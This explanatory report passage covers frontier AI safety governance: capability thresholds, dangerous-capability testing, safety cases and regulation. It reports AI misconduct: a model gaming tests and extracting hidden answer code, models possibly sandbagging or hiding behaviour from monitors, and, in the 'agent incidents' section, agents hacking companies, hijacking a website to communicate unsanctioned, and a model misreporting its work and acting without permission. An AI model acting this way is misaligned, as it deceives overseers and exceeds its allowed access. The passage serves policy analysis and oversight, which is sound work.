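None of the three states has set a capability threshold in law. New York instead requires each large developer to explain how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it applies safeguards once a model reaches them. Compute and revenue determine which developers must look for dangerous capabilities, but the developers set the thresholds themselves.

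This division of labour answers one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's best objections to capability triggers. If a company came under the law only after finding a dangerous ability, it would have a reason not to look for one. Dangerous abilities may also first appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. The New York act requires the company to look regardless, although how it establishes that a model has crossed a threshold depends largely on testing.

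OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels separately for each danger it tracks. The most precise definition concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model is Critical in this area if, among other things, it can produce an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3 "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and keep up that pace for several months. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has safeguards to match. Reaching High calls for misuse safeguards that resist attempts to bypass them, detect harmful use, and limit some access to vetted users.

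Google DeepMind's framework uses *Critical Capability Levels* for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research, with separate levels for models whose reasoning might help them evade control. It describes a model at one of these levels as posing a "heightened risk of severe harm", but defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". When a model reaches a level, the framework recommends how well to protect its weights, on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. It also lists safeguards against misuse that the company "may" adopt, but does not promise to adopt.

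Anthropic's May 2025 policy, version 2.2, used numbered AI Safety Levels. A model moved from ASL-2 to ASL-3 if, for example, it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections. These required safeguards good enough that attackers with realistic resources could not reliably obtain information that "greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm relative to other available tools". Anthropic had not yet defined the equivalent standard for ASL-4. In February 2026, it replaced this policy with version 3, which dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

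Some of these definitions are much easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone with OpenAI's internal records could in principle measure a fivefold acceleration, but two honest experts could disagree indefinitely about whether a risk is "heightened" or help is "significant".

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, measured this vagueness in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

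Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall was therefore due to companies lacking measures that at least one competitor had already accepted.

Thresholds were among the weakest parts of the frameworks. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for stating their capability thresholds as numbers, and most relied on wording such as "meaningful uplift". No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round a model's refusals succeed. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had shown in advance that its chosen pairs of capability levels and safeguards would keep the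 remaining risk within the limit it claimed to accept.

The percentages deserve some caution because the researchers graded documents, so a company with good practices and a thin document scores badly. They could check whether a threshold existed, but not whether it was set at a sensible level. The criteria were deliberately aspirational. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. A different scoring scheme could easily change the rankings. AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and other practices, puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. The finding that numbers are missing is more reliable, because any reader can check it against the published frameworks.

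Defenders of the companies can say that the science is young, and the scores partly support this. Even a company that combined the best practices would score only 39% for risk analysis, compared with 75% for governance. Companies that wanted to write precise thresholds would have few good examples to copy.

Immaturity does not explain every case. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. Whatever xAI's reasons were, a company that sets its own thresholds can remove them when a model exceeds them.

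New York's new law will require a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within thirty days. If the company fails to follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But it is difficult to prove that a company has broken a vague promise, so unless regulators also insist on precision, the fines may encourage companies to write even vaguer thresholds.

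### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *risk threshold* limits the harm itself, stated as a severity and a likelihood. For example, it might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance each year that a model contributes to the deaths of more than fifty people. A *capability threshold* limits a model's ability to do something that may lead to harm, such as how much it helps an untrained person make a weapon.

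None of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance as both a severity and a probability, though some gave one of the two. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but the company does not give the probability it would accept. If an event that kills a thousand people has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, the expected toll is a hundred deaths a year. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death every thousand years. OpenAI's definition is compatible with accepting either risk. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, and defines no tolerance for loss of control.

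The state laws have the same gap. In New York and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The laws set exact thresholds for severity but require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The definition does settle part of the dispute over marginal risk, because it excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Legislators therefore chose something close to a pre-AI baseline for information that a model gives out, and a developer cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer.

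Some further arithmetic shows how the two types of threshold relate. Take the hypothetical attackers from earlier, who make twenty attempts a year and succeed 1% of the time without a model's help. Suppose a regulator will tolerate 0.3 successful attacks a year in total. If safeguards keep nine in ten attackers away from the model, the two who still get help may have a success rate of *s*, where

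*2 × s + 18 × 1% = 0.3, so s = 6%*

If the safeguards stop only half of the attackers, the sum changes:

*10 × s + 10 × 1% = 0.3, so s = 2%*

The same risk threshold permits a model that raises the success rate to 6% in one case but only to 2% in the other. A developer that announces a capability threshold without a risk threshold has in effect assumed how well its safeguards work and how many attackers there are, and outsiders cannot check those assumptions. This is a good reason to publish a risk threshold even while the probabilities are rough guesses.

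The number of attackers can also change while the model stays the same. If there are thirty attempts a year and safeguards still keep nine in ten from getting the model's help, the 27 unaided attempts alone produce 0.27 expected successes. That leaves 0.03 for the other three, or 1% each, which is the same success rate as the unaided attempts. The total therefore stays within the limit only if the model gives attackers no help at all. A company would have to monitor conditions outside the company to notice such a change. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring such factors, including attackers' capabilities.

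## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

A developer that has set a capability threshold still has to find out whether a model has reached it. Testers can't test for the harm directly, because that would mean letting a model attack a real hospital or help someone make a real pathogen. They therefore pick a safer task that stands in for the harm, try to get the model's best performance on it, and compare the result with what people can do. Someone then has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, often from evidence that leaves room for doubt.

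### A cyber test from start to finish

One harm covered by OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity is a break-in at a company by an attacker who has a model do all the work. A model reaches this level if it can automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", in the wording reproduced in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

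Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a task that can serve as a proxy for this harm. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, beginning with reconnaissance. AISI also gives models capture-the-flag puzzles, in which they break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, but each puzzle tests only one skill, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across several machines.

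The testers then try to bring out the model's full ability, a step called *elicitation*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute told the model to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The token limit mattered because the model was still getting further with more tokens when it reached 100 million.

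For comparison, AISI estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours. Nobody appears to have timed it. Even in the institute's separate suite of shorter cyber tasks, testers timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a later saved version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

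Ten attempts is a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% with 6, so luck could explain much of the difference between the two checkpoints. A better sign of improvement is that the newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. The exact rate may not matter much to an attacker who can try repeatedly, since ten independent attempts with a 30% chance each give a 97% chance of at least one success.

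AISI did not say whether these results put Mythos Preview over a threshold like OpenAI's. It concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained a foothold in them. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. OpenAI's threshold requires "reasonably hardened" targets, so even ten successes in ten attempts would not have settled whether the model had crossed it. Someone would still have had to judge how much of the ability would remain against a competent security team. AISI is now building defended networks, partly because undefended ones are now too easy for the results to show which of the best models is stronger.

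### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological thresholds usually concern how much a model helps a person, so the most direct test is to compare people who have the model with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

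Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common laboratory virus that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

Too few people succeeded for this result to show that the models were useless. If one more person had succeeded with a model and one fewer without, the model group would have had the higher success rate, 6.5% against 5.3%. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

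They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered people's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The results for partial progress were more consistent, since the group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

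The trial is good evidence of what untrained people did with the models of summer 2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, but poor evidence of what a determined person could do with a current model. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

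These models had outperformed experts on written biology tests but gave novices at most modest help in the lab, a finding that probably matters beyond 2025. A developer that relies on written tests may therefore declare too early that a model has reached a threshold. But even a precise measurement of 1.4 times would not settle whether the help was "significant" under a vaguely worded threshold.

### Time horizons

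Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research need a broader measure, because the work involves many kinds of task. The best-known one comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates models. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which in its simplest form is

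*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task.

METR gets the human times by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. It then tries the model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. For the real test, it runs the model six times on each task in a separate set, and human reviewers check any runs that look like cheating. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

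A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In January 2026, METR noted that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

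The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who set a threshold by extending the trend line would need to allow for this.

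The most serious problem is that the test suites have too few tasks hard enough for the newest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't, so that it can place the model between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos Preview also reached the limit of AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks, solving all six of the longest every time.

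Cheating made the next result even harder to read. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

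| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

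Results from real work also suggest that test scores make models look more capable than they are. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code to run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do outside tests. He has a point about messy work, but the estimated completion rate doubled in seven months, and a dangerous task might be more like the tidy, checkable ones. An attacker breaking into a computer, for example, usually knows at once whether the attempt has worked.

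### Why a low score is weak evidence

A success shows that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but a failure doesn't show that it can't. For example, a model that succeeds at an attack one time in five will fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time, and a tester who stopped there could easily conclude that it lacked the ability.

More attempts would fix that, but they would not fix poor elicitation. In its suite of shorter tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do. When Mythos Preview failed at "Cooling Tower" in April, AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The failure was weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished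 the task a month later, so anyone who had relied on the April score to call the model safe for industrial systems would have been wrong about its successor.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. The cheating METR caught raised the model's scores, but a model that can identify a test could also deliberately underperform, and testers might then conclude that it lacks a capability it has. METR worries that further training could teach models to hide bad behaviour from monitors rather than give it up. It thinks a conventional test before release cannot determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

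An accurate score can go out of date even if the model does not change, because the non-model gains described earlier, such as better tools, can arrive after the test. A low score therefore applies only to the model with the tools it had when tested. Testers can partly allow for this by giving the model better tools than its users are likely to have and by repeating the tests after release.

### Deciding under uncertainty

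OpenAI dealt with this problem by reversing the burden of proof. It tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 1 September OpenAI declared that the model, now named GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might act on a mere possibility. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, *M* the cost of treating it as harmless if it does, and *W* the cost of restricting it if it doesn't. Restriction has the lower expected cost when

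*p × M > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W / (W + M)*

If a missed danger is a hundred times as bad as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict the model once *p* exceeds about 1%. If it is ten times as bad, the cutoff is about 9%. Tests as uncertain as these will rarely bring the probability below 1%, so a developer that takes catastrophic harm seriously will often have to act as though its model has reached the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

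The usual defence of this approach, that a mistaken restriction errs on the safe side, is only partly true because *W* includes everything people would have done with the model. In cybersecurity, defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, and AISI reports that defenders have already made significant advances in finding them with recent models. A restriction that keeps a hospital's security staff from finding a flaw leaves the hospital exposed to anyone who finds it by other means. Developers can reduce this risk by giving vetted defenders access, but small organisations and independent researchers may still go without.

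Sceptics also doubt that *M* is as large as the companies suggest. According to Epoch AI, they argue that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but safeguards may have prevented harm from a dangerous model, and serious attacks may take months to prepare or discover.

Developers do not apply the presumption of danger to every level. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found that the model had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. A few convincing demonstrations can show that a model has reached a level, but to show that it has not reached the next one, Anthropic has to argue that no one could bring out the stronger ability with better tools or more effort. Any reason to think a low score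 understates the model's ability weakens that argument. Still, a developer that never made a negative finding would have to treat every model as having reached the highest level, which would make the levels useless.

When the main test fails, evaluators can use other evidence, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement is plausible, but OpenAI had supplied those scores, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of this requirement, and it cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

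METR had much deeper access at Anthropic between August and October 2026. In a report published on 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

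A doubling may cross one company's threshold but not another's. According to a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. OpenAI's Critical level involves a fivefold acceleration over 2024. The two companies use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but even the top of METR's range would fall well short of fivefold.

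Outsiders can do little to check either conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up their own work.

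## Judging safety: safety cases, audits and alignment tests

Once a developer has to treat a model as dangerous, someone must decide whether its safeguards are good enough for the planned use. Older safety-critical industries often make that decision with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The operator has to persuade a regulator that a plant is safe before running it.

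### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A usable claim specifies a harm, a limit and a use, for example that offering a model to certain customers for a year will add no more than a stated number of successful cyberattacks. "The model is safe" is too vague to test. The developer needs a new case if the use changes, for example if a model that was assessed as a chatbot can now run programs and browse the internet.

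The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For frontier models it usually takes one or more of these forms:

- *The model is unable.* It can't do the harm even with good tools and many attempts. The evidence comes from capability tests.
- *The model is prevented.* It could do the harm, but filters, access controls, sandboxes and monitoring stop it or its user. The evidence comes from testers who try to defeat these measures.
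- *The model can be trusted.* It could do the harm but would not try. The evidence comes from alignment tests, training records and studies of the model's internal workings.

A strict capability-based criterion in effect accepts only the inability argument. That argument is the simplest to make, but it stops working once models become capable enough. Prevention also gets harder as models get better at evading controls. Trust may eventually be the only argument left for a model more capable than its overseers, but the evidence for it is currently the weakest.

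A reviewer then looks for weaknesses in the argument, and someone with authority decides whether to go ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The process doesn't require approval from anyone outside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cites the release of GPT-5.3-Codex as an alleged result of such arrangements. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity but released it without some of the safeguards that critics thought the rating required.

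### A short safety case for a model with dangerous cyber skill

Suppose tests have shown that a model can break into industrial control systems. Its developer can't argue that the model is incapable of such attacks, so it claims instead that *offering the model for one year to 200 vetted security firms, only through the developer's own servers, will add no more than 0.1 successful attacks on critical infrastructure, whether by users or by the model itself.* The figures are invented and continue the earlier example, in which attackers make twenty attempts a year and the model raises their success rate from 1% to 5%.

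| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting keeps out nine in ten attackers | Testers pose as security firms and apply for access | Attackers log in with a genuine firm's stolen password |
| Filters stop three-quarters of the attempts that get past vetting | Testers try to disguise harmful requests | Someone finds a disguise that always works |
| Thieves have at most a 5% chance of copying the weights | Hired hackers attack the developer's servers | One employee can copy the weights alone |
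| The model stays within its task when it works as an agent | Logs of agent runs and alignment tests | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test |

Each aided attempt adds 4 percentage points to the chance of success. Vetting leaves two attackers with access and filters stop three-quarters of their attempts, which leaves an average of 0.5 aided attempts a year. If thieves copy the weights, all twenty attempts get the model's help. The added attacks by users and thieves are therefore about

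*(0.5 × 4%) + 5% × (20 × 4%) = 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06*

This is within the limit of 0.1. But a reviewer would question whether the filters work as well against people who got past the vetting. An attacker who can pass for a security firm may also know how to disguise a request, and genuine security work often looks like an attack. If the filters stop neither of the two attackers, the first term rises to 0.08, the total becomes 0.12, and the claim fails. The reviewer could then reject the case, approve a shorter list of firms, or ask for tests in which the same people try to get past both layers.

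The sum leaves out attacks by the model itself, which are much harder to estimate. Suppose the developer watches 1,000 agent runs and never sees the model leave its task. When *n* trials produce no failures, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on the true failure rate at about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 runs. If customers start a million runs a year, as many as 3,000 could still go wrong, though most of these failures might be trivial. By the same rule, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure to show that fewer than one in a million fails.

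Even three million clean runs would mean little if the model could tell that they were tests, so a trust argument needs evidence about more than test behaviour. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes a real attempt to gather some. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examine four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
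- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean record is reassuring only if an attempt would have shown up.

### The agent incidents of 2026

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that the model involved was unreleased.

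Other incidents were similar. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. They also used more than ten other sites for unsanctioned communication. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three companies during cyber tests, and disclosed a fourth case in September. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error the same month to contact an outside chatbot.

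Vetting customers would not have helped in any of these cases, but capability rules might have. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models that had reached the Critical level, and the company did not determine that Astra might have reached it until 7 August, weeks after the attack. If the framework had required these safeguards at a lower level, they could have covered the agents in July. But a capability test could have shown only that the agents were able to break into a company. To prevent the attack, OpenAI also needed to know whether the sandbox would contain the agents and whether they would try to leave it.

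Alignment tests can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to a limited number of staff. When they used it for real work, the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

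Alignment results also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned update, in September. It had released GPT-6 Astra early that month despite rating that model Critical for cybersecurity. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

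Jain's reasons were about the model's behavior, so a rule based only on capability would have given OpenAI no reason to treat the update more strictly than its predecessor. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so the decision is weak evidence of what a company would do with a misaligned model that its customers liked.

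### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, even if no release is planned yet. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

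According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, OpenAI would look for training tasks that a model could pass by cheating and track whether the model recognises when it is being tested. For containment, it would keep attacking its own sandboxes to find weaknesses. It would also store records of agent runs in a form that nobody can alter. Training would pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

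Another staff member would look for flaws in the case, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent report, and the training team would have to reply to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. After investigating a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

thezvi considers this far better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff, and count an attempted violation as an incident even if safeguards prevent it. The second change matters because a blocked attempt is evidence about alignment, while a company that counts only successful ones learns mostly about its sandbox. He also worries about relying on lists of risks, and with reason, since a developer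 can answer every item on a list and still be caught out by a danger that isn't on it.

OpenAI has since put some of these ideas into practice. The Insider describes Control Room, a system that tracks models across the company's research computers. Every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, and staff or an automated monitor can stop a task within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it works again. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet.

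In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a framework for the whole industry that, like the company's own, combines capability and safety criteria. A developer could pass each of a series of capability thresholds only by demonstrating sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people can still monitor the model reliably. OpenAI proposed measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text.

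### What the law requires

OpenAI can rewrite its own guidelines at any time. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring a safety case. It obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way.

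The code's Safety and Security chapter contains a test of *risk acceptance*. For each systemic risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the developer normally sets measurable tiers based at least partly on capability. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The developer then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, leaving a margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it judges all of these risks acceptable.

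The developer must also send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies this decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is effectively a safety case, although it isn't called one. Its main weakness, which the Seoul commitments share, is that developers choose their own tiers and margins.

The Commission can challenge these choices. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with New York's $3 million for a repeated violation.

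It is less clear how far these rules apply to models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets European and Californian law, covers models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might come under that exception, but the wording is ambiguous.

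American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. California counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A hack that injures nobody could easily meet neither condition, even though it might be a valuable warning.

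This weakness extends beyond the United States. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Audits are becoming more common in state law. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which The Business Times describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. Illinois's mandatory yearly audits begin in 2028. But none of the three states' frontier laws sets a maximum level of risk for releasing a model. An auditor can find that a company has followed its own framework and still think the framework allows too much risk.

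### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, which National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* summarises as four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The signatories specifically promised to ensure that their models do not hack technical systems in unintended ways, which had happened in July.

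National Law Review notes that the accord imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it also lacks a common auditor and a single testing method. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

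Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA (2026). Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can at least see whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, and each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a company with modest controls that work could pass. Whoever writes a safety case has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a harder question and one the accord doesn't cover.

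### Objections and replies

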